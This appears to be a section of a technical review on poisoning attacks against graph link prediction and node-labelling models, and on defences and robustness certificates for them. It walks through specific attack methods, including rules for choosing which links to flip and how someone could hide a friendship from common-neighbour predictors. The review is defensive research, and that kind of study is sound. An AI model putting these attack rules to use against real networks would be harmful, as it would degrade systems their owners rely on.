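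To see how much this helps, imagine a lookup table that stores the poisoned Facebook network and predicts a link wherever it finds one. It learns nothing, yet it would score as follows:

| Change to the network | AUC of the lookup table | Share of its predicted links that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20% | 0.999 | 83% |
| Add 90% | 0.995 | 53% |
| Delete 20% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Delete 90% | 0.55 | 100% |

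False links hardly affect AUC because they are so few among eight million unlinked pairs. An AUC near 1 after false links are added is therefore no evidence of robustness. Node2vec, LINE and SDNE lost accuracy as the number of false links grew, so they did worse than simply storing the links would.

The results for deletions are more informative. With half the links deleted, the lookup table would have an AUC of 0.75, so an embedding whose AUC stays close to 1 must be predicting most of the deleted links. HOPE was an exception on Polblogs, where its accuracy fell sharply once 60% of the links were deleted.

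The lookup table may also explain why deletions did slightly more harm than additions when Mara and colleagues compared all the rules on reconstruction. In that comparison, deleting links by degree did the most harm.

### Inside or between groups

Chen and colleagues object to using DICE against link prediction. In their tests of CNE, the most disruptive additions were between groups, as DICE recommends. The most disruptive deletions were also between groups, except for one that cut off a member of the karate club. They conclude that an attacker should delete links between groups as well as add them, because deletions inside a group can have almost no effect.

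We can check this argument on the karate club with the simplest link predictor, which scores two people by how many friends they have in common. Their own friendship doesn't affect this count, so the score for each real link is the same as if we had hidden that link. The table shows how well the count separates the 78 real links from the 483 unlinked pairs. We assign people to factions by the club they joined.

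| Flip | Real links whose score changes | Unlinked pairs whose score changes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.692 |
| Delete 1–2, inside a faction | 14 fall | 9 fall | 0.662 |
| Delete 5–7, inside a faction | 2 fall | 3 fall | 0.687 |
| Delete 1–32, between factions | 0 | 20 fall | 0.703 |
| Add 6–30, between factions | 0 | 8 rise | 0.687 |

Here DICE is right about both deletions and additions. Deleting the link between members 1 and 32, which disturbed CNE more than any other flip that left the club connected, makes this predictor more accurate. It removes evidence for friendships between the factions, and none of the 20 pairs affected are friends. Deleting the link between members 1 and 2 makes the predictor less accurate. They have seven friends in common, and each of those friends loses a common friend with member 1 and another with member 2, although both pairs are real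 links.

The same reasoning applies to seven of the club's 11 links between factions. These links belong to no triangle, so deleting any one of them can't lower the score of a real link. Only four of the 67 links inside a faction belong to no triangle.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as damage, since CNE's sensitivity scores don't measure accuracy. An attacker who wants to hide contacts between the factions would probably do best to delete links between them, while one who wants worse predictions overall may do better deleting links within a faction. The check covers only one simple predictor, and the effect on CNE's accuracy might be different.

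DICE also relies on links mostly joining similar nodes. Mara and colleagues added links between differently labelled nodes in a university database, where every existing link joined different kinds of things, such as students and courses. Node2vec then labelled the nodes more accurately than before.

### A genetic search for the worst flips

Some searches that don't start from DICE seem to arrive at the same pattern. Yu and colleagues designed the Euclidean distance attack to disturb the distances between DeepWalk's vectors. For each node i, they compare its distances to all other nodes before the attack, D_i, with those afterwards, D̂_i. The attack scores

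$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\rho(D_i, \hat D_i)\big| ,$$

where ρ is the correlation. The score is zero if the attack stretches all distances equally and approaches 1 if the old distances no longer predict the new ones.

A genetic algorithm searches for flips with a high score. It starts with 20 candidate attacks, keeps the best four, and forms new ones by exchanging flips between candidates or replacing flips at random. Yu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 rounds, which requires up to 20,000 DeepWalk embeddings, although most searches settled within 500 rounds. The karate club has only 37,674 ways to delete one link and add another, so trying every such attack would take less than twice as long as the full 1,000 rounds.

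In the published example from the karate club, the algorithm deleted the link between nodes 23 and 29 and added one between 4 and 19. The numbering must start at zero, because members 23 and 29 aren't friends. In the usual numbering, the attack deleted the link between 24 and 30 and added one between 5 and 20. Yu and colleagues describe the added link as joining two communities, but members 5 and 20 both followed Mr. Hi. The link joins two communities only if we divide the club more finely, as the paper does elsewhere with four communities.

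In the experiments, most added links were between communities and most deleted links were inside one. This pattern seems to give DICE only limited independent support. The search used no labels, but 86% of the friendships in the karate club are inside a faction, so random deletions would show much the same pattern.

Yu and colleagues tested their search on community detection and node classification, not link prediction. On the karate club, they tried budgets of 1% to 7%, or up to five links, and DeepWalk's vectors for four communities gradually mixed until the communities could no longer be told apart. They published the karate club's accuracy scores only as charts, but give figures for a network of 107 *Game of Thrones* characters. There they used the search against HOPE, a method it was not designed to attack. With a budget of 1%, the search lowered classification accuracy from 0.913 to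 0.866, while DICE lowered it to 0.892. At 6%, DICE did more damage, lowering accuracy to 0.829 compared with 0.837 for the search. The search is more useful when the attacker can make only a few changes, although DICE also had the advantage of knowing the true groups.

### Choosing links by their effect on groups

VIKING, the attack by Gupta and Chakraborty, works like DICE but chooses links more selectively. The attacker calculates what share of each node's neighbours belong to the node's own group, then scores every candidate flip by how much it would reduce these shares across the network. In the karate club, member 20 has two friends inside the faction and one outside. Deleting an inside friendship lowers the share from two thirds to a half, while deleting the outside one raises it to 1. When VIKING can only delete, it therefore removes links inside groups, the deletions that Chen and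 colleagues consider a waste.

On Cora, these deletions harmed link prediction hardly more than random ones. The results for average precision on two other networks are very different from each other:

| Model | Citeseer, no attack | Citeseer, VIKING | Polblogs, no attack | Polblogs, VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by factorisation | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| DeepWalk, by skip-gram | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
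| node2vec | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The attacker deleted 1,000 links in each network, which is 6% of Polblogs but a much larger share of Citeseer. Gupta and Chakraborty give Citeseer 7,388 links, while Mara and colleagues count 3,668 for the same number of papers. If the lower figure is right, the attack removed more than a quarter of the links, and much of the damage may come from the number of deletions rather than how VIKING chose them.

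On artificial networks with built-in groups, deleting links even improved link prediction with skip-gram DeepWalk, whichever attack chose the links. Gupta and Chakraborty suggest that the poisoned networks contained simpler shapes that were easier to tell apart.

VIKING needs group labels, but a version that is given only 10% of them and predicts the rest did about as well. The links VIKING chose in Cora and Citeseer had no obvious distinguishing feature. They lay on about as many shortest paths as other links, and they joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, so a rule based on degree alone would not have picked the same ones.

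### Hiding a friendship from a simple predictor

Similarity scores need no training, so the attacker can work out the effect of a flip by hand. Waniek and colleagues studied nine of these scores. The simplest counts common friends. Others adjust this count for how many friends the two people have, or give less weight to common friends who have many friends themselves. For each of the nine, finding the best set of changes is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it. In practice, it is enough to try two simple rules.

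One rule deletes links that complete a triangle with a hidden friendship. If Ann wants to hide that she knows Bob, she drops her links to people who also know Bob, starting with those connected to several of her hidden friends. The other rule adds links to create decoys, which are other pairs that now look more likely to be friends. To do this, Ann befriends someone who doesn't know Bob but knows many people Ann doesn't.

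Suppose member 9 of the karate club wants to hide an unrecorded friendship with member 33. The Jaccard score divides the number of friends the two members share by the number of people who are friends with at least one of them.

| Member 9's choice | Friends in common with 33 | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 0.25 |
| Drop member 34, a common friend | 2 | 0.17 |
| Drop member 1, who is not a friend of 33 | 3 | 0.27 |
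| Befriend member 2, who is not a friend of 33 | 3 | 0.23 |

Dropping a friend whom two people don't share makes the hidden link between them easier to find, because their common friends then make up a larger share of the friends who remain. Waniek and colleagues found that random changes often had this effect.

They also tested the rules on phone calls between 248,763 people. Ten randomly chosen people each tried to hide five different sets of three contacts, with five changes per set. Deleting links worked far better than adding them, which had almost no effect, and mixing the two rules gave no further benefit. In smaller networks, adding links also helped, but deleting them was still better. Sun and colleagues found the reverse for DeepWalk, where adding links did more damage, so advice for hiding from one kind of predictor may not work against another.

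*Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, included the karate club among its smaller networks. The goal was to hide ten links with up to 40 changes. The club has only 78 links, so that many changes would substantially restructure it.

### Whether simple predictors are sturdier

An early test of the iterative gradient attack suggests that simple predictors resist attacks no better than embeddings, so switching to them would probably not protect a cautious owner. In *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018) computed flips against a graph auto-encoder and tried them on other predictors. They compared these flips with an adapted DICE, which deletes links that touch the target pair and then connects the pair to distant nodes. The table gives the share of target links that each attack hid.

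| Predictor | Co-authors: DICE | Co-authors: gradient | Yeast proteins: DICE | Yeast proteins: gradient | Facebook: DICE | Facebook: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph auto-encoder | 2% | 56% | 2% | 70% | 0% | 53% |
| DeepWalk | 50% | 77% | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| node2vec | 44% | 71% | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Common neighbours | 83% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Resource allocation | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 91% | 100% |

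Resource allocation counts common neighbours but gives less weight to those with many links. A rule that needs no model did nearly as well as the gradient against both simple scores, but it failed almost completely against the auto-encoder, where the attacker needed optimisation. Random flips hid at most 11% of the links from any predictor, but they fell anywhere in the network, so random flips that touch the target would be a fairer baseline.

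The comparison here is uneven, so the simple scores may not be the weakest predictors, even though they look like it. Chen, Shi and colleagues used the simple scores to rank every unlinked or hidden pair, but tested the embeddings on only a small part of these. A hidden link is easier to push out of the top of a much longer list. Even before the attack, counting common neighbours found only 31% of the hidden Facebook links, compared with almost 100% for the auto-encoder.

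The budgets were also large, allowing an attacker as many flips as there were links touching the target pair, an average of 190 on Facebook. DICE needed about 93 flips to hide one Facebook link from DeepWalk. With only three flips, the gradient attack hid 68% of the co-author links with two or three links next to them, but 10% of those with more than 30.

Waniek and colleagues report that, for the simple scores, dense networks are easier to attack than sparse ones. This may be partly because they measured how far accuracy fell relative to its starting point. In a sparse network, many hidden pairs have no friends in common, so there is little accuracy to lose.

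Simple scores do have one clear advantage, because the damage stays local. If an attacker flips the link between two people, the common-neighbour count changes only for pairs that join one of them to a friend of the other. For members 1 and 32, that is 20 of the club's 561 pairs. This gives little help to an owner worried about one important pair, since a few flips nearby can still hide it. But an attacker who wants to ruin predictions throughout a large network has to make changes throughout it.

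## Defences and proofs of robustness

Switching to a simple predictor limits how far the damage spreads. An owner who keeps an embedding or a graph neural network can check the links that matter most, clean the graph, change the training, or choose a model whose robustness they can prove. Researchers have tested most of these defences on node labelling, and far fewer on link prediction.

### Checking the most sensitive links

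Chen and colleagues suggest using their sensitivity scores to decide which links and missing links to protect. The network's owner might check a sensitive link against a second source, or hold back a new one until somebody confirms it.

They didn't measure how much protecting pairs would help, but their published scores allow an estimate. In Polbooks, the worst flip scores 16.91 and the 15th worst scores 14.64. If the owner protected the top 14 pairs, an attacker could switch to the 15th and still move the predictions 87% as much as with the worst flip. Protection works a little better in Karate. Leaving aside the deletion that cuts off member 12, protecting the link between members 1 and 32 lowers the worst remaining score from 2.52 to 1.96.

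Most of the worst flips in Polbooks are additions, so protecting only the existing links would not prevent most of them. The owner can check each new link when it appears. If the attack has already happened, the owner has to look for false links by calculating how much removing each link would change the predictions.

The fast sensitivity formula is a poor tool for this search because it can badly underestimate the effect of deletions. Retraining is safer, and retraining without each of the 441 Polbooks links in turn would take under seven minutes. A high score is still only a reason to look more closely, since real links can also score highly, as the one between members 1 and 32 in the Karate club does.

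### Cleaning the network before training

A common way to clean a network is to delete links between nodes that have little in common. Jaccard-GCN compares the features of two linked nodes, such as the words in two papers, and deletes the link if the overlap is below a threshold. In the earlier example, it would delete the false link between the robot paper C and the bird paper D.

The measured benefit of cleaning the network for link prediction is small. In *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023) added random false links to Cora, equal in number to 60% of the true ones. Cleaning raised the AUC of a graph neural network from 0.697 to 0.702. On the original network, it lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.841, presumably because many real citations join papers with few words in common.

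Cleaning also fails against an attacker who plans for it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and designed attacks against seven, which they chose before running any experiments. Against Jaccard-GCN, for example, an attacker can add false links between nodes with similar features. All seven defences lost a large part of the robustness that earlier papers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended graph neural network.

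SVD-GCN failed worst. It keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, much as DeepWalk does when it compresses its own matrix. The defence relies on the observation that one well-known attack mostly changes the weaker patterns. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave more weight to edge flips that fit the strong patterns and so survive the compression, which reduced accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

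ProGNN, which learns a cleaned network and a model together, at first seemed harder to beat because the edge flips found against it worked only if the model's owner trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Optimising the flips against several models with different seeds solved this problem.

All these tests concern node labelling, and nobody seems to have tested defences of link predictors in the same way. But the weakness is in the filter rather than the task, because an attacker who knows that a rule deletes unusual-looking links will add links that look normal.

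### Training against simulated changes

An owner can also alter the network repeatedly during training, so that the model learns not to depend on any one link. DropEdge deletes a random set of links at each step. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Cora, it raised AUC from 0.697 to 0.730 with 60% false links, but lowered it from 0.811 to 0.802 with 20%.

Adversarial training uses the most harmful changes instead of random ones. If A′ is the network the owner has and θ the model's parameters, a version for link flips would solve

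$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|A'' - A'\|_0 \le 2f} L(A'', \theta) .$$

The inner problem is to find the f flips that raise the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to lower that worst loss. This can help even if A′ is already poisoned. If the attacker made at most f flips, the true network is among those the search covers, so a low worst-case loss means a low loss on the true network too, provided the search finds the worst flips.

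For CNE, this kind of training would have the unwanted side effect of pushing up the probabilities of thousands of unlikely links. A missing link with a predicted probability of 1% contributes 0.01 to the loss, but it would contribute 4.6 if the attacker added it. With the vectors held fixed, the flips that increase the loss most are therefore those that contradict the model's most confident predictions.

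A training penalty based on sensitivity, which Chen and colleagues left for later work, would account for retraining, but it would take a lot of computation. The sensitivity already contains second derivatives of the objective, so training against it would require third derivatives.

Most of the computation in adversarial training generally goes into searching for the worst change. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this search for attacks on node features by deriving a formula for the worst change against a simplified model. Under this formula, well-connected nodes receive larger changes. On Cora and Citeseer, training against this attack recovered much of the accuracy lost to it. These results are for node labelling, and the formula doesn't apply to link flips.

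### False links as false answers

The defence with the best evidence for link prediction comes from Zhou and colleagues. They separately measured the effects of false links in the model's input and in its training labels. On Cora, 60% false links in the input alone lowered AUC from 0.869 to 0.749. The same share lowered it to 0.806 when only the training labels were affected, and to 0.697 when both were.

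They propose two versions of a method called RGIB. The self-supervised version makes two randomly altered copies of the network and represents each pair of nodes by a vector in each copy. Training then minimises

$$\lambda_s L_{\text{links}} + \lambda_a R_{\text{align}} + \lambda_u R_{\text{spread}} .$$

L_links is the usual error in predicting links. R_align is low when a pair has similar vectors in both copies, which keeps a prediction from depending heavily on a link that one copy lacks. R_spread is low when different pairs have different vectors. Without R_spread, false answers tend to collapse the vectors of many pairs into a few clusters. The three λ values weight these terms.

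The reliability version estimates how trustworthy each link is and uses these estimates to sample both the input links and the training labels. A KL penalty keeps the estimated probabilities close to a fixed value, which prevents the model from rating every link as trustworthy.

The table gives AUC on Cora. The attack is Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues designed for node labelling.

| False links | Ordinary training | Reliability version | Self-supervised version |
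|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| 20%, random | 0.811 | 0.831 | 0.893 |
| 60%, random | 0.697 | 0.759 | 0.834 |
| 20%, Nettack | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| 60%, Nettack | 0.701 | 0.761 | 0.805 |

These gains are large, but part of the self-supervised version's lead comes from being a better predictor before the attack. Under Nettack at 20%, it lost 9.6 points of AUC, while ordinary training lost 7.2 and the reliability version lost 3.5. At 60%, both versions lost less than ordinary training did.

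Nettack is also a weak test. At 20%, it lowered the undefended model's AUC to 0.797, barely below the 0.803 produced by random false links in the input, and it took no account of the defence. For both reasons, we can learn little from it about a determined attacker. An attacker who knew about RGIB could look for false links that the reliability estimate would accept. The random noise consists only of added links, so it doesn't test deletions.

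False links did less damage on a Facebook network, where people have many more links. With 60% random false links, ordinary training still reached an AUC of 0.944, and the self-supervised version raised this to 0.964.

### Richer information about the nodes

A model with more information about the nodes should depend less on the links. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested this by using language models to turn the text attached to each node into features. They combined eight such methods with three graph neural networks and compared the resulting 24 models with the same networks using simple text features such as word counts. They retrained every model on the poisoned data.

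The table gives the percentage of nodes that a graph convolutional network labelled correctly. TAPE, one of the eight methods, prompts GPT-3.5 for a likely label and an explanation, and a smaller language model turns the text into features. The attack, Metattack, changed 20% of the links.

| Network | Simple features, clean | Simple features, poisoned | TAPE, clean | TAPE, poisoned | TAPE, poisoned and then cleaned |
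|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 74.6 | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Pubmed | 86.2 | 74.1 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| Amazon products | 66.0 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Computer science papers from 2023 on | 57.7 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

TAPE lost less accuracy than simple features on all four networks. The effect was clearest with GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. On Pubmed, GraphSAGE with TAPE lost only 0.4% of its accuracy. But with the richer features from LLaMA-2, the convolutional network lost 17% of its accuracy on Pubmed, compared with 14% with simple features.

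The last column of the table shows a cleaning method that deletes links between nodes whose text features are too different. It resembles Jaccard-GCN, but the better features seem to make it much more effective. On three networks, results were better on the cleaned data than on the original network, so the filter may have removed unhelpful real links as well as false ones. The attacks were not designed to account for the filter, and an attacker who did so could add links between papers with similar texts.

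This is good evidence that informative text makes a model rely less on links when labelling nodes, but weaker evidence that it does so when predicting links. Ma and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other tasks because graph neural networks pool information in the same way whatever the task. However, a false link doesn't change the node labels in the training data, whereas in link prediction it becomes a wrong training example. TAPE's features also include a guess at the label the model has to predict, and there is no equally direct hint about whether two papers cite each other.

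Karate and Polbooks can't settle the question because they have no node features, so a false link can't be checked against anything else in the data. A researcher could extend Polbooks by collecting descriptions and reviews of all the books, like those Newman used, and giving CNE a higher prior for pairs with similar texts. Repeating the 5,460 flips would then show whether the text makes the predictions less sensitive.

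### Certificates by partition and vote

Every defence so far might fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) introduced the first certificate that protects graph neural networks against changes to links. This certificate covers evasion attacks and applies to the labels of individual nodes.

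Poisoning is harder to certify because the proof has to cover retraining. The main approach is to split the network's links into separate parts and train one model on each. The models then vote on each node's label, and the majority wins. A fixed formula called a hash function assigns every possible link to a part, regardless of which other links the network contains. Adding or deleting a link therefore changes the training data of only one model, and so at most one vote on each node.

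Suppose 60 models vote on the topic of a paper, and 40 choose biology and 20 choose physics. In the worst case, each flip moves a vote from biology to physics and narrows the gap by two. After nine flips, biology still leads by 31 to 29. After ten, the vote is tied at 30 each. The certificate therefore covers ten flips if ties go to biology, and nine if they go to physics. In general, the number of flips is

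$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Moving a link from one pair of nodes to another counts as two flips.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything, including the hash function. But the proof assumes that training is deterministic, so that a model trained on unchanged links always produces the same vote. This isn't always true in practice, since even a different graphics processor can change the result of training.

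Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, use this approach in their PGNNCert method. One version works as described above. Another treats each link as two one-way links and puts all links leaving a node in the same part. A flip can then change two votes, so the 40 to 20 majority would withstand only five flips, or four if ties went against it. But an attacker who adds a fake node with any number of links to existing nodes changes only one vote.

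On Cora-ML, a larger version of Cora, PGNNCert with 60 parts labelled 67.5% of nodes correctly. For 58.8% of nodes, the label was correct and certified against changes to 25 votes. When Metattack made 40 changes, accuracy fell only to 66.1%, but that attack wasn't designed for a group of voting models.

### What the certificates cover

PGNNCert certifies the labels of nodes and of whole graphs, such as whether a molecule is toxic. It doesn't certify predicted links.

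*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* compares certificates for node labels with a baseline that uses only node features and is therefore immune to link flips. PGNNCert's certified accuracy was below the baseline's accuracy on every network tested, so discarding the links would be a better defence against link flips alone.

The cause is sparsity, since Cora-ML has only 7,981 links among 2,810 papers. With 60 parts, each model is trained on about 133 links. Plain voting was less accurate than the baseline beyond roughly 30 parts. But the owner needs many parts for a strong guarantee, because even a unanimous vote can withstand at most half as many flips as there are models.

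The paper's own method, ST-GPA, adds links to each part before the final training. A graph neural network trained on the part predicts the nodes' labels. The method then links the pairs of nodes that this network most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second network on the enlarged part. The added links made it possible to use 800 parts with only about ten original links in each.

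The paper calls this step link prediction, but the step adds links to improve the training data for labelling nodes, not to recover the true missing links. ST-GPA proves that a node's label will stay the same after a stated number of changes to the links, the training labels, or both. This certificate doesn't cover the links added by the link prediction step.

ST-GPA's improvement over ignoring links is fairly small. In a comparison of different graph neural networks, it reached about 76% accuracy before any link changes, while the baseline scored between 68% and 74%, depending on the network. ST-GPA also depends on links mostly joining nodes of the same class. On artificial networks, it began to help when about 60% of links did so, and it worked well when more than 70% did.

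An attack designed for a single graph neural network hardly affected ST-GPA. Nobody yet knows how to optimise an attack against hundreds of models trained on separate parts, so we can't tell how far the true robustness exceeds the guarantee.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, certify against an attacker who changes node features by a limited amount but leaves the links alone. Their method, QPCert, also certifies node labels, but without splitting the data. It uses the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose training has a single best solution. QPCert replaces the training with equations that this solution must satisfy and searches for the worst possible change to the features. For networks of finite width, the guarantee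 holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

When the features were poisoned, models that used the links usually had higher certified accuracy than a model that ignored them. Links are therefore a useful second source of information when the features are poisoned, just as features are when the links are poisoned.

### A certificate for predicted links

Chen and colleagues named robustness certificates for link prediction as future work in 2021, but none seems to have been published yet. The closest method may be PORE, a 2023 method that Li and colleagues cite, which gives recommender systems a probabilistic guarantee against poisoning. Recommenders also predict links, but they usually have far more links per customer than a citation network has per paper.

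The voting proof itself would carry over. Each model could vote yes or no on whether two nodes are linked, and a flip would still change at most one vote, provided each model's examples of unlinked pairs did not depend on the other parts. This would hold even if the attacker added the target link.

With 60 parts, each model would see a sixtieth of the true links and treat the rest as missing, so most votes would probably be "no". A unanimous "no" would be certified against at least 29 flips, but 60 models that output "no" for every input would get the same certificate. A useful certificate would have to cover enough correct "yes" answers, which would be difficult on Karate because each model would have an average of only 1.3 links to learn from.

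The method of Gosch and colleagues would also be hard to adapt to CNE. CNE's vectors satisfy an equation too, in which pulls and pushes balance, but many different arrangements may satisfy it. A proof would have to cover every arrangement that training might reach.

The owner of a very small network can get a guarantee by brute force. Chen and colleagues retrained CNE after every possible flip, which produced all the information needed to certify each prediction against one flip, for that program, random seed and computer. The owner only has to check whether any retrained model moves the prediction across a chosen threshold.
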